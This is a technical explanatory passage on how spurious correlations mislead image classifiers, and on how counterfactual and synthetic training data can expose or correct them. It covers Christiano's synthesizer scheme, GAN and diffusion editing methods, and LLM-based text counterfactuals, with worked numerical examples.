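Yudkowsky expects the user to settle the ambiguity, since the data needed to settle it automatically are missing. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was less worried about this, writing in a comment on Arbital, the site that hosted the page, that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say about two rival classifications of a new image. He thought the hard part would be motivating the system to ask. Someone replied that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what a user wants, can't rely on having already solved that problem. Pretrained models have made Christiano's view more plausible, at least for everyday labels such as "tank".

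Taylor and colleagues (2016) put the same problem first in a list of eight research topics, asking how to train systems to notify people when the training data leave the classification of a new case highly under-determined. Notifying people is a more modest goal than correction and requires no generated pictures.

### Christiano's scheme

Christiano came to generated data while working on a different problem. Spurious correlations do harm when the training data differ from the data a system meets in use, which Christiano calls test data. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes removing this difference. The system makes its decisions first, and a random draw then picks a few of them for a person to label and add to the training data. Because the system can't predict which cases will be picked, it can't treat the two kinds of data differently. A tank classifier that relied on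 brightness would eventually receive some dark tanks with the right label. Christiano concludes that spurious correlations would be unlikely to make a capable learner trained this way behave badly in any predictable way.

The drawback is that a competent person has to stay available for as long as the system runs. In *Synthesizing training data*, an undated post on Arbital, Christiano therefore considers whether a generator could produce future cases in advance. For simplicity, the system trains each morning and makes its real decisions later in the day. The basic scheme has four models.

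The actor predicts what a human overseer would recommend for each observation. In the tank example, the actor is the classifier and the overseer is the teacher. On the morning of day 30, the actor trains on observations from earlier days, all marked "day 30", and that afternoon it receives new observations with the same mark. But some of the new ones will visibly come from day 30, for instance because a calendar in the picture shows the date. No training example combined that mark with that calendar, so nobody knows how the actor will respond to these. Christiano uses the date as a simple stand-in for more serious changes, especially those that AI systems cause once people start using them.

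The distinguisher estimates the probability that an observation is test data rather than training data. It trains on earlier days' observations of both kinds, weighted equally, and uses each one only once so that it can't memorise them. If the probability exceeds 99%, the system stops and warns the user. Christiano also keeps the actor's training one day behind, so that the actor doesn't become better than the distinguisher at telling test data from training data. After a few cloudy days in the field, the distinguisher would probably flag dark tanks, which is useful, but it would also flag every picture with a calendar in it.

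The synthesizer is a generator that fills the gap. Its payoff for producing an observation $x$ is

$$R(x)=P_D(\text{test}\mid x),$$

where $P_D$ is the distinguisher's probability. Its products then join the training data for both the actor and the distinguisher. This second part matters, because the distinguisher learns to label any recognisable fake as "training", and the fake then earns very little. Another bright tank earns little as well, since it looks like the old training photographs. A convincing dark tank earns a lot, provided that dark tanks have already turned up in the unlabelled test data. The synthesizer can edit older observations instead of inventing new ones from nothing.

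The censor makes the synthesizer's job easier by hiding parts of the test data. Christiano's example is a message that the pope publishes every morning, with the date and a cryptographic signature. A synthesizer couldn't forge tomorrow's signature, but it could take an old message, change the date and blank out the signature. The censor would blank out the signature on the real message too. It must hide enough for the distinguisher to assign at least a 1% probability to the observation being training data, and its loss is the number of bits it hides.

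The simple form of the censor could easily hide the wrong thing. Suppose every training photograph is either a bright picture of a tank or a dark picture of a forest, and a new photograph is dark but has a tank covering 3% of it. The censor can make the new photograph look like training data by hiding its brightness, which affects every pixel. Or it can blank out the tank, leaving what looks like a dark forest with a patch missing. Blanking out the tank should work because the synthesizer can make forest pictures with similar patches, and it requires hiding far fewer bits than concealing the brightness.

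Christiano's more elaborate version would probably avoid this. The censor may apply any program to the observation, such as one that summarises the parts it removes. Another model, the evaluator, predicts which of two censored versions a person would find more useful. Anyone looking for tanks would prefer the version that still shows the tank. The evaluator learns this from judgements people make each morning on pairs that the synthesizer has produced.

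### Rewarding examples that cause mistakes

The post ends with adversarial synthesis, the variant that comes closest to a remedy for learned biases. The synthesizer can still be rewarded for producing data that look like test data, but it can now also be rewarded for producing an example that the distinguisher classifies as possible test data and on which the actor does badly. Developers already give extra weight to difficult examples in a training set. Adversarial synthesis would extend this to difficult examples that the training set lacks.

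"Doing badly" is hard to define. A photograph of a tank completely hidden by fog would defeat any classifier, and training on it would not help. Christiano wants examples of mistakes that the actor could learn to avoid, preferably in situations that are likely or where a mistake would be serious. One test is to ask the user whether the actor ought to be able to do better. Another is to train the actor on a few similar examples and see whether it improves quickly. The second test needs less human effort but requires correct labels, since an actor can also quickly learn to reproduce wrong ones.

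Christiano calls the scheme "not very good" and values it mainly as a sign that the problem is not impossible in principle. He writes that sampling from the real data may be quite difficult, that the synthesizer and censor have extraordinarily complex roles, and that the general form of censoring is "completely outlandish" given the learning techniques of the time. The main doubt is whether the synthesizer can anticipate the next day's data at all. If it can't, the censor may have to hide so much that the actor lacks the information it needs.

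Part of this is out of date, because a modern image generator can produce a convincing dark tank without much trouble. But someone still has to know that dark tanks are worth producing, or have unlabelled photographs that contain them. The scheme also still depends on human judgement, although the overseer saves time by labelling the synthetic observations in the morning instead of staying on call all day.

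### Proposals on LessWrong

*Ambiguity Detection*, which the user TurnTrout posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2018, tries to catch ambiguity without generating any counterfactual examples. An ordinary two-class classifier divides every possible input between its two classes, so even a picture of random noise counts as a tank or a forest. TurnTrout would add the answer "unknown" and penalise the classifier for the share of all possible inputs that it assigns to the other classes. In outline, the loss becomes

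$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda R(W)+g(V).$$

Here $R(W)$ is the usual penalty for model complexity, weighted by $\lambda$. It is meant to stop the classifier from drawing a tiny separate region around every training photograph. The quantity $V$ is the share of inputs that the classifier does not label "unknown", and the function $g$ turns $V$ into a penalty large enough to matter.

In the extreme tank data, the smallest simple regions might be "bright with a tank" and "dark without one". A dark image with a tank would fall outside both, so the classifier would output "unknown", which is the right time to ask a person.

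Measuring $V$ is a serious obstacle. There are about $10^{72{,}247}$ possible colour pictures of only 100 by 100 pixels, and a random sample of them is almost all noise. The post suggests several approximations, including searching for the edges of each class with adversarial examples, and recommends a first trial on inputs small enough that every possible one can be listed, but it reports no results. The proposal also allows the classifier to get a few training examples wrong to keep its regions small, and in the milder tank data those could well be the 50 exceptions.

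The 2022 suggestion involves generated pictures and builds on earlier work at Google. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started with random noise and gradually adjusted it towards whatever an image classifier recognised as, say, a banana. This worked poorly until they also required the picture to have some of the statistics of natural images, such as correlations between neighbouring pixels. When they did the same for dumbbells, the pictures included a muscular arm, which stood out to them because they already knew what a dumbbell was. They suspected that the network had never seen a dumbbell without someone holding it, and thought that such pictures could help people correct faulty training.

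The technique became known as DeepDream. In September 2022, the LessWrong user Q Home asked in *Can you force a neural network to keep generalizing?* whether anyone had used its output as training data. In the proposal, a developer first trains a network to separate pictures of cars from pictures of dogs. The developer then uses the network to distort a copy of every picture, so that the cars look more like dogs and the dogs more like cars. The developer retrains the network to classify both the original and the distorted collections, uses it to make a third collection, and repeats the process for as many rounds as seem useful.

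Q Home hoped that each round would push the network towards deeper features. A network that recognises cars by their wheels will misclassify a poodle on wheels. To classify the distorted pictures correctly, it might have to learn that a real dog has one head, not ten melted together. The proposal doesn't filter the pictures for realism, and their strangeness is meant to help push the network towards these deeper features.

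One commenter thought the idea wasn't fundamentally bad but that the post "underspecifies the math severely", and that the mathematical versions that came to mind appeared to be false. The commenter suggested reading about adversarial training and methods for generalising to new kinds of data. Q Home answered that people should be able to discuss an idea about learning before anyone has put it into equations. That may be so, but the post also doesn't say how far to distort each picture. This matters because the pictures apparently keep their original labels, and a picture of a dog that has turned into a good picture of a car should no longer be labelled a dog.

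### The procedure in six steps

Adversarial synthesis already contains all the parts of the general procedure. Without the days and the censor, it looks like this.

1. Train the classifier. The input is a set of labelled examples and the output is a classifier, $f_0$. The hidden assumption is that the labels follow the core feature. If a clerk labelled whole rolls of film by the date, the procedure starts from the wrong task.

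2. Generate inputs that would change its answer. The input is $f_0$ and an example $x$, and the output is an edited example $x'$ that $f_0$ puts in a different class. This step assumes that the generator can change one feature and leave the rest alone. A generator trained only on bright tanks and dark forests may change both together.

3. Filter for realism. The input is the edited examples and some real ones, and the output is the edited examples that the discriminator accepts. The assumption here is that the discriminator can recognise a picture as realistic even if it has seen none like it. Dark tanks are missing from the extreme data, so a filter that rejects whatever is missing will throw out exactly the pictures the classifier needs.

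4. Assign or check the label. The input is $x'$, perhaps with the original $x$ and its label, and the output is the pair $(x',y')$. This assumes that the teacher knows which feature the label stands for and can still make it out in the edited picture.

5. Retrain. The input is the original examples together with the new pairs, and the output is a new classifier, $f_1$. The step assumes that there are enough new examples to weaken the correlation, and that the editing leaves no trace of its own. Adding 500 darkened tanks and 500 brightened forests to the extreme data would make brightness useless as a clue. But if the editor slightly blurred every picture it darkened, "dark and blurred" would become a new way to recognise a tank.

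6. Repeat from step 2 with $f_1$. The input is the new classifier and the enlarged training set, and the output is another classifier or a decision to stop. This assumes that a labelling method that worked in one round will still work in the next. Once the classifier relies on tanks, the easiest way to change its answer may be to remove the tank, and an edited picture should then no longer keep its old label.

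The proposals differ most at step 4. Yudkowsky has the user label the counterfactual examples, Christiano has the overseer do it, and Q Home apparently reuses the original picture's label. None of them lets the classifier label its own counterfactual examples.

### One photograph

A very small classifier shows how much the label matters. Let $b$ be 1 for a bright photograph and −1 for a dark one, and let $t$ be 1 if there is a tank and −1 if there isn't. The classifier computes

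$$s=w_b\,b+w_t\,t,\qquad P(\text{tank})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Suppose step 1 produces the weights $w_b=3$ and $w_t=0.5$, so the classifier relies mostly on brightness. For a bright photograph of a tank, $s=3.5$ and the probability of "tank" is 97.1%.

In step 2, the generator darkens the photograph and leaves the tank in place. This gives $s=-3+0.5=-2.5$, so the probability falls to 7.6% and the answer changes to "forest". Suppose the picture looks real enough to pass step 3.

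In step 4, the teacher labels it $y=1$ for "tank" or $y=0$ for "forest". Step 5 then makes one training update with the usual rule, which at a learning rate of 1 adds $(y-P)\,b$ to the brightness weight and $(y-P)\,t$ to the tank weight, where $P$ is the 7.6% from step 2. The table shows both possible outcomes.

| Label on the dark photograph | Brightness weight | Tank weight | P(tank), dark photograph | P(tank), original photograph |
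|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 3.00 | 0.50 | 7.6% | 97.1% |
| "Tank" | 2.08 | 1.42 | 34.3% | 97.1% |
| "Forest" | 3.08 | 0.42 | 6.6% | 97.1% |

If the photograph is labeled "tank", the update shifts a lot of weight from brightness to the tank. A second update on the same photograph raises the probability of "tank" to 66%, so the classifier now gives the right answer. If the photograph is labeled "forest", the update shifts the weights slightly in the opposite direction, which makes the bias slightly worse. The change is small because the classifier already gave that answer with 92% confidence.

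The original photograph gets 97.1% in every row. The probability for a dark, empty forest doesn't change either, because it depends only on the sum of the two weights, which stays at 3.5. A developer therefore could not tell which label had been right by testing on more bright tanks and dark forests.

The result therefore depends on what labels the darkened photograph. If the classifier labels it, the label is "forest". A second model trained on the same 1,000 photographs may well give the same answer, because it could also have learned to rely on brightness. A rule that copies the original label gives "tank", which is correct here because the generator didn't change the tank. If the generator had also painted over the tank, the rule would have labeled an empty forest "tank". A person who knows the task is to find tanks will label the photograph correctly as long as the tank is still visible.

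## How counterfactual examples are generated

The worked example assumed a generator that could darken a photograph without changing the tank. Building one is difficult because generators also learn from photographs, often the same biased ones as the classifier.

### Why plain sampling fails

A developer might first train a generator on the tank photographs and use it to produce new ones. The generator learns to match its data, including the correlation between brightness and tanks. In the milder version, 95% of the photographs with tanks are bright, so about 95% of the generated tanks will be too. Ten thousand new photographs, half of them with tanks, would include about 250 dark tanks and 4,750 bright ones, and the rule "bright means tank" would still be right 95% of the time. In the extreme version, the generator has no dark tanks to learn from.

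*Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020) makes this point about ImageNet, where a ladle often appears with a hand holding it. The researchers found that features such as background and viewpoint predicted an image's class up to eight times better than chance. Strong correlations remained after they added images sampled from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained in competition with a discriminator.

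*Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) describes the extreme case with coloured digits. If every zero in the training data is red, a variational autoencoder, a common type of generator, can't produce a green one. Their research group, the Autonomous Vision Group, mapped the output of such a generator and found clusters of red zeros and yellow eights, but no blue zeros.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of picture that a generator might produce. Let $X$ be the picture and $A$ its brightness.

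- Association, $P(X\mid A=\text{dark})$, gives pictures like the dark ones in the data. In the tank example, nearly all of these are empty forests.
- Intervention, $P(X\mid \text{do}(A=\text{dark}))$, gives pictures that the generator has made dark whatever they contain, so half would still have tanks.
- A counterfactual, $P(X_{A=\text{dark}}\mid A=\text{bright},X=x')$, is one particular bright photograph $x'$ as it would have looked in the dark.

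Plain sampling reproduces associations. To break the correlation, the generator has to intervene, changing brightness and keeping the tank.

### The standard objective

Most methods start from an existing input and look for the nearest plausible one that the classifier assigns to another class. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write this as

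$$\min_{\tilde x}\; d(x,\tilde x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\tilde x)<0\;\text{ and }\;\tilde x\in\mathcal{M}.$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $\tilde x$ is the edited version and $d$ is a distance between them. The classifier's score $f$ is positive for the original class and negative for the other. The data manifold $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of inputs that look like real data.

Keeping the edit small helps to find learned biases. The small classifier from the previous section has score $s=3b+0.5t$, where brightness $b$ and the visibility of the tank $t$ here vary smoothly between −1 and 1. A bright photograph of a tank scores 3.5. Lowering $b$ by $3.5/3\approx1.17$ brings the score to zero. Fading out the tank instead would require lowering $t$ by $3.5/0.5=7$, but $t$ can fall by at most 2. The nearest photograph that the classifier labels differently is therefore mainly darker.

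Without the plausibility condition, the search has a much cheaper option. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and gets a score of 3.5, and that the weights have an average size of 0.02. Now shift every number by 0.006 in whichever direction lowers the score. The total effect is

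$$30{,}000\times0.02\times0.006=3.6,$$

which is enough to change the answer. On the usual scale of 255 brightness levels, each number has moved by about one and a half levels, and nobody would notice. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. It satisfies the first condition and is extremely close to the original, but it tells a person nothing about tanks or brightness. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, point out that adversarial attacks and counterfactual explanations have the same goal, but that people perceive the attack's changes as noise.

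Requiring realistic pictures helps, but Bender, Herrmann and colleagues note that even among realistic pictures, a classifier's score has small local quirks that a search for the smallest change can exploit. Their method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), first trains a smoother copy of the classifier and uses that copy's score to guide the search instead. They also argue that exposing the classifier's flaw matters more than picture quality.

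### True and false counterfactuals

The objective doesn't measure whether the edit changes the right feature. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) therefore uses a teacher to compare each original with its edited version and label the result a true or false counterfactual. For example, when the classifier's answer changes from "tank" to "forest", the counterfactual is true if the edit removed the tank and false if it only darkened the picture.

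In the paper's example of a true counterfactual, an edit removed the granulosa cells from a "growing" ovarian follicle in a microscope image, and the classifier changed its answer to "primordial", as a human expert would. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a false counterfactual, using a classifier for blond hair. When the generator edited images of blond women to change the classifier's answer, it sometimes produced images of blond men.

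A false counterfactual reveals the bias when the two photographs differ only in brightness. Brightness must have changed the answer, because a classifier that relied on tanks would have answered "tank" both times. A true counterfactual doesn't reveal the bias, since the answer was supposed to change, but it doesn't rule the bias out either, because the classifier may use brightness on other photographs. If the edit both darkens the picture and fades the tank, nobody can tell which change altered the answer.

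Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) needs a teacher to judge whether each counterfactual is true or false, because the answer depends on what the label is supposed to mean. CFKD adds the false counterfactuals to the training data with their original labels. Ordinary validation accuracy may reflect the same bias as the training data, so CFKD decides which version of the classifier to keep using the share of true counterfactuals among those made from validation images.

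### Editing inside a GAN

One way to change a single feature is to edit the latent vector, the list of numbers that a GAN turns into a picture. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2021) gives the example of a GAN trained on faces in which hats and glasses tend to appear together. Moving the latent vector in the direction that adds glasses also adds a hat.

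To avoid this, they generated 10,000 faces, labelled them with ordinary classifiers and fitted a linear boundary in the latent space for each attribute. Let $w_t$ be the direction that adds the target attribute, such as a hat, and $w_g$ the direction that adds the other, such as glasses, both of length 1. With $b_g$ as the offset of the glasses boundary, they replace the latent vector $z$ with

$$z'=z-\frac{2\,(w_g^\top z+b_g)}{1-(w_g^\top w_t)^2}\,\big(w_g-(w_g^\top w_t)\,w_t\big).$$

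The last bracket is the glasses direction with its hat component removed, so moving along it leaves the hat score unchanged. The fraction is the step size that exactly reverses the glasses score.

Suppose the latent space has two dimensions, with no offset, and the tank direction is $(1,0)$, the brightness direction is $(0.6,0.8)$ and the photograph is at $(1,1)$. The photograph's tank score is 1 and its brightness score is 1.4. Moving straight along the brightness direction until the brightness score is reversed leads to $(-0.68,-1.24)$, where the tank score is also negative and the tank has probably disappeared. The corrected step leads to $(1,-2.5)$, where the brightness score is −1.4 and the tank score is still 1.

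Labels specify which features to separate. Someone had to label the glasses, and someone would have to label brightness. Even these labels don't help with the extreme tank data, where every bright photograph has a tank and no dark one does. The two sets of labels are identical, so fitting them the same way gives $w_g=w_t$. The denominator of the fraction is then zero, and no direction changes one feature without the other.

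Ramaswamy and colleagues also take their labels from a classifier. Both pictures in a pair get the label that the ordinary hat classifier gives the unedited one. They reason that the classifier is more accurate on unedited pictures, because most of them show a common combination of attributes. But if it mislabels an unedited picture, the edited one gets the same wrong label.

Holding everything else fixed can also be wrong. Making a face older should usually turn the hair grey, as Dash and colleagues point out, and a photograph of a tank at night shouldn't keep the sharp shadows of noon. Their system, ImageCFGen, requires labelled attributes and a diagram, drawn by people, of which attributes affect which others. An encoder $E$ first captures what the attributes don't determine, such as a particular person's features. The system then changes the chosen attribute and everything that depends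 on it, and a generator $G$ redraws the picture:

$$x_c=G\big(E(x,a),\,a_c\big),$$

where $a$ is the original list of attributes and $a_c$ the changed one. If the diagram is wrong, the result may still look convincing.

### Directions learned from biased data

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification*, try to avoid needing labels for the spurious feature. As with the hats and glasses, the problem is correlation. If most smiling faces in the data are women's, moving a face along a "smile" direction learned from that data also makes it look more feminine. They prove this for a simplified latent space in which one group of numbers represents the target feature and another represents the spurious one. Whenever the two features are correlated, a linear classifier fitted to the target labels gives weight to the spurious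 numbers.

They use this contamination to find the spurious feature. Fitting the classifier twice, with different penalties on large weights, gives two directions that mix the features in different proportions. Suppose one changes the tank by 1 unit and brightness by 0.8, and the other changes them by 2 and 1. Subtracting half of the second from the first gives

$$(1,\,0.8)-0.5\,(2,\,1)=(0,\,0.3),$$

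a direction that changes only brightness. Their theorem says that suitable proportions exist, provided the data contain some exceptions to the correlation.

Subtracting 0.8 times the second direction instead gives $(-0.6,0)$, which changes only the tank. We can't tell from the two directions alone which result to use. Zhang and colleagues try many combinations on a few images and have either a person or a pretrained model such as CLIP check that the target feature stays the same. They acknowledge that target labels alone can't guarantee a fair classifier, and say the extra information is easy to get. That seems right for smiles, which CLIP can recognise, but a specialised medical feature would probably require an expert.

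*Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* also avoids labels for backgrounds and viewpoints. It uses BigGAN, a GAN that takes the desired class as an input, and finds the main directions in which BigGAN's internal features vary. Earlier work had found that these directions often correspond to changes in the camera or scene. The researchers keep the class fixed and move along the directions by random amounts, choosing the changes in the same way for every class so that they carry no information about the label. The method relies on the class labels and on what BigGAN learned about many kinds of object to separate the class from other features, and it can miss any feature that the main directions don't capture. The researchers also tried to edit real photographs by finding matching latent vectors, but the GAN couldn't reproduce the photographs fully, so they transferred the style of generated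 pictures onto the real ones.

### Building a picture from separate parts

Sauer and Geiger put the separation into the generator's architecture. Their counterfactual generative network has one part for the object's shape, one for its texture and one for the background. The shape part produces a mask $m$, the texture part a foreground $f$, and the background part a scene $b$ without the object. A fixed formula combines them pixel by pixel:

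$$x=m\odot f+(1-m)\odot b.$$

Where the mask is 1, the pixel comes from the foreground, and where it is 0, from the background.

During training, all three parts receive the same class label and together learn to reproduce images made by BigGAN. Additional losses make each part perform its own task. One pushes every mask value towards 0 or 1, another makes the foreground resemble small patches taken from the object, and a third removes any prominent object from the background. After training, each part can receive a different label, which allows a billion combinations of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For example, the network can draw a rabbit with a cabbage's texture, set in a valley, and the classifier learns to label the image "rabbit" from the shape.

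The additional losses are necessary to separate the parts of the picture. Without the texture loss, the mask covered nearly the whole picture, so the texture part drew everything. Those pictures scored 198.4 on a standard measure of quality, close to BigGAN's 202.9. The complete network separated the parts but scored only 130.2. Other faults included patches of sky in the textures of distant birds and, occasionally, a dog's snout left in a background.

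The network needs no labels for texture or background, but its designers had to decide that pictures consist of shape, texture and background. For ImageNet, it also relied on pretraining. BigGAN supplied realistic objects and scenes, and U2-Net, a network trained on 10,553 images to find the main object, helped separate object from background. Sauer and Geiger say that the approach breaks down in scenes with several objects and in medical images, which may have no clear foreground. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) adds that a fixed set of parts doesn't generalise to cases where the number of factors is unknown.

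Brightness would be hard to handle even in the tank example, because it affects the foreground and background together. The network could put a sunlit tank in a dark forest, which would weaken the correlation between tanks and background brightness. But the tank would still be bright, and a classifier could learn to detect a bright patch.

### Following the classifier's gradient

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise. During training, it receives photographs with varying amounts of added noise and learns to estimate that noise. It can then generate a new picture from pure noise, or start from a partly noisy photograph and generate a picture similar to the original.

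Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, use the classifier to steer this process. They add half the usual noise to a photograph and then remove it over 100 steps. At each step, the model estimates the clean picture $\hat x_0$, and the method shifts its next output in the direction

$$\nabla\big[C_c\log p(y\mid\hat x_0)-C_d\,d(x,\hat x_0)\big].$$

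The first term raises the classifier's probability for the new class $y$, and the second keeps the picture close to the original. $C_c$ and $C_d$ set the balance between them. The classifier receives the estimated clean picture because it was never trained on noisy ones. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) also found that gradients from noise-free pictures worked better.

With an ordinary classifier, this still produced tiny changes that resembled adversarial noise. Augustin and colleagues therefore add a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, whose gradients correspond to more visible features. They use the second classifier's gradient but limit the angle between it and the first classifier's gradient. As long as that angle is below 90 degrees, a small enough step still raises the first classifier's probability for the new class. The pictures are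 much clearer, but they may partly show features that matter more to the second classifier than to the one being examined.

Jeanneret and colleagues don't use a helper. Their method, ACE, runs an ordinary adversarial attack on the picture but passes the picture through a diffusion model before the classifier receives it:

$$\min_{x'}\;L\big(F_\tau(x'),\,y'\big)+\lambda\,d(x',x).$$

The filter $F_\tau$ adds a little noise and then removes it, which erases the fine patterns that attacks usually exploit. The loss $L$ is low when the classifier assigns the filtered picture to the new class $y'$, and $\lambda$ controls how close $x'$ stays to $x$. Because the filter can also alter unrelated details, such as the hair in a picture where only the smile should change, ACE finishes by marking the regions that changed most and restoring the rest from the original. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual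 Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) also works without the helper, using a visual explanation of the classifier's decision to choose which region to edit.

Restoring unchanged regions suits a smile better than brightness, which covers the whole picture.

These methods use the classifier's gradient to decide what to change, rather than starting with a list of separate features. This is useful because a biased classifier's gradient will tend to change the spurious feature. Whether that feature can change alone depends on the diffusion model's training data. If the model was trained only on the 1,000 tank photographs, darkening a picture may also erase the tank, because nearly every dark picture in the training data was an empty forest. In the CFKD paper, Bender and colleagues describe this kind of failure in other methods, which swap one majority group for another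 and leave the correlation unchanged. A model pretrained on a wide range of photographs should be better at darkening a picture without erasing the tank.

### Moving along one direction at a time

Steering a diffusion model with gradients is slow, and the smallest change that flips a classifier's answer often alters several features at once. For the small tank classifier, that change darkens the picture by 1.14 and fades the tank by 0.19. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz et al., 2026) addresses both problems with a system called DiDAE.

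DiDAE uses a pretrained image model, such as CLIP, to turn a photograph into a list of numbers $z$. A dictionary provides directions in this space, each intended to represent one feature. To edit feature $k$, the system changes its coefficient from $c_k$ to $c_k'$ and moves $z$ along the corresponding direction $v_k$:

$$z'=z+(c_k'-c_k)\,v_k.$$

A diffusion model then turns $z'$ back into a picture, using a second code extracted from the original photograph to preserve details such as pose and layout. The whole edit requires no gradients.

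*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) describes the first version, which reversed the sign of the coefficient or took whatever step would mirror the classifier's score. The later paper reports that any fixed step factor was too weak for some pictures and pushed others outside the range of real data. Its version instead moves the coefficient to the highest or lowest value found in a validation set. Reversing the small tank classifier's answer takes a change of 1.17 in brightness or 7 in the tank. Each can change by at most 2, so with DiDAE only the brightness edit would cross the boundary.

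The dictionary can come from three sources. If people have labelled the features, the system can align directions with the labels. Without labels, it can use the directions in which the image model's numbers vary most, but these need not correspond to single features. On a simple test with squares, this recovered the foreground and background shades but mixed up the horizontal and vertical positions. The third source is a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of directions and represents each picture with only a few of them. Bender, Kunz and colleagues used a public one with 6,144 directions for CLIP. Pretraining on broad data then separates the features, and a person only has to judge what the edited pictures show.

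DiDAE produced about 48 counterfactuals per second on the squares and 14 on celebrity faces, compared with about 0.02 for SCE on both. On the faces, SCE changed the classifier's prediction more reliably. Its edits also changed the prediction of a separately trained copy in 96.5% of cases, compared with 58.9% for DiDAE. This check is meant to exclude adversarial noise, but it isn't conclusive, because SCE often changed the prediction by painting masks and textures onto the faces, and such patterns can fool both networks.

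An edit that works numerically may also fail when it is turned into a picture. Researchers deliberately trained a classifier to rely on water jets to tell fireboats from lifeboats. One unrelated direction was calculated to change the classifier's answer for 309 pictures, but only four remained after the system generated them and checked both the answer and the intended feature. The water-jet direction fell from 444 pictures to 92 and ranked first. On ImageNet, many edits also changed more than intended. Adding "tracks" to a picture of a railway car often rearranged the entire scene, sometimes removing the car. Bender, Kunz and colleagues suspect that ImageNet classes cover too many different kinds of picture for moving in a straight line between them to work, but they haven't tested this.

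### Rewriting text

People wrote the early counterfactuals for text. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), paid workers revised negative film reviews to make them positive without unnecessary changes. These edits change the core feature, so they are true counterfactuals when the classifier's answer also changes.

Language models can now do the rewriting, and the objective carries over with a different measure of distance. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures how often the classifier's prediction changes and how much of the original survives:

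$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\text{edit distance}(x,x')}{\max(|x|,|x'|)}.$$

Changing "I loved every minute of it" to "I hated every minute of it" replaces one of six words, so the word-level similarity is 0.83. The study also checks whether the edits fall on the words that human annotators marked as the reasons for the label. An edit that changes the prediction without changing any of those words would be a good candidate for a false counterfactual.

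Asking a language model once to rewrite a text often fails to change the classifier's prediction. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), the language model rewrites the text, the classifier checks the result, and if the prediction hasn't changed, the language model tries again with feedback. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words, or the language model's own written criticism. The process stops at the first success because further edits can undo it. The table compares a single request with iFlip using written criticism, with Llama 3.3-70B as the language model and BERT as the classifier. Similarity measures how close the original and rewritten texts are in meaning, where 1 means identical.

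| Text | Predictions changed, single request | Predictions changed, iFlip | Similarity, single request | Similarity, iFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.4% | 99.6% | 0.868 | 0.895 |
| News topics | 41.6% | 90.0% | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| Sentence pairs, first sentence edited | 40.2% | 56.6% | 0.903 | 0.821 |

The gain on news topics came with much larger edits, perhaps because turning an article about sport into one about business takes a lot of rewriting.

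The instructions largely determine which kind of counterfactual the language model produces. iFlip's instructions require only a different prediction, so it can produce either kind, and checking the classifier's prediction doesn't distinguish the two. *UNMASK* instructs the language model to remove a suspected cue and preserve the correct label, so any edit that follows the instruction and changes the prediction is a false counterfactual. In both cases, the language model learned during pretraining how to change one property of a text and keep the others.

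*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warns that editing text can introduce new spurious features, for example if people or programs asked to rewrite sentences without negation habitually use some other wording instead.

True counterfactuals can also mislead a classifier if the edits are too narrow. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) considers a task with two core features, of which editors change only one. Suppose a review praises both the acting and the plot, and an editor makes it negative by rewriting only its comments on the acting. The praise for the plot now appears under both labels, so training on the pair teaches the classifier to ignore that praise, as it would a spurious feature.

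## What a second discriminator can and cannot filter out

Generators make two kinds of mistake that matter for retraining. An edited photograph may look wrong, for instance because the tank's outline has smeared into the trees. Or it may look realistic but have the wrong label, as when the generator paints over the tank and the photograph is still labeled "tank". A realism test can catch only the first kind. Catching the second requires checking the label, and a filter that does one of these checks well can be useless at the other.

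### What a realism score measures

During training, the discriminator receives real and generated pictures in equal numbers. For each picture $x$ it outputs $D(x)$, the probability that the picture is real. Training pushes $\log D(x)$ up on real pictures and $\log(1-D(x))$ up on generated ones. If $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ are the frequencies of $x$ among the real and the generated pictures, training tries to make

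$$p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log\big(1-D(x)\big)$$

as large as possible for every $x$. At the maximum the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ is zero, so $p_{\text{data}}(x)/D(x)=p_{\text{gen}}(x)/(1-D(x))$, and therefore

$$D(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}.$$

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues), the paper that introduced GANs, proves this for a discriminator with unlimited flexibility and data. The result leaves $D$ undefined for pictures in neither collection.

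The score compares how often a picture appears in the data with how often the generator makes it. Sharpness, correct shadows and other aspects of realism affect the score only through these frequencies. A flawless picture gets a low score if the generator makes it more often than it appears in the data. If the generator matches the data's frequencies exactly, every picture scores 0.5 and the discriminator can't filter anything out.

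### The four groups of photographs

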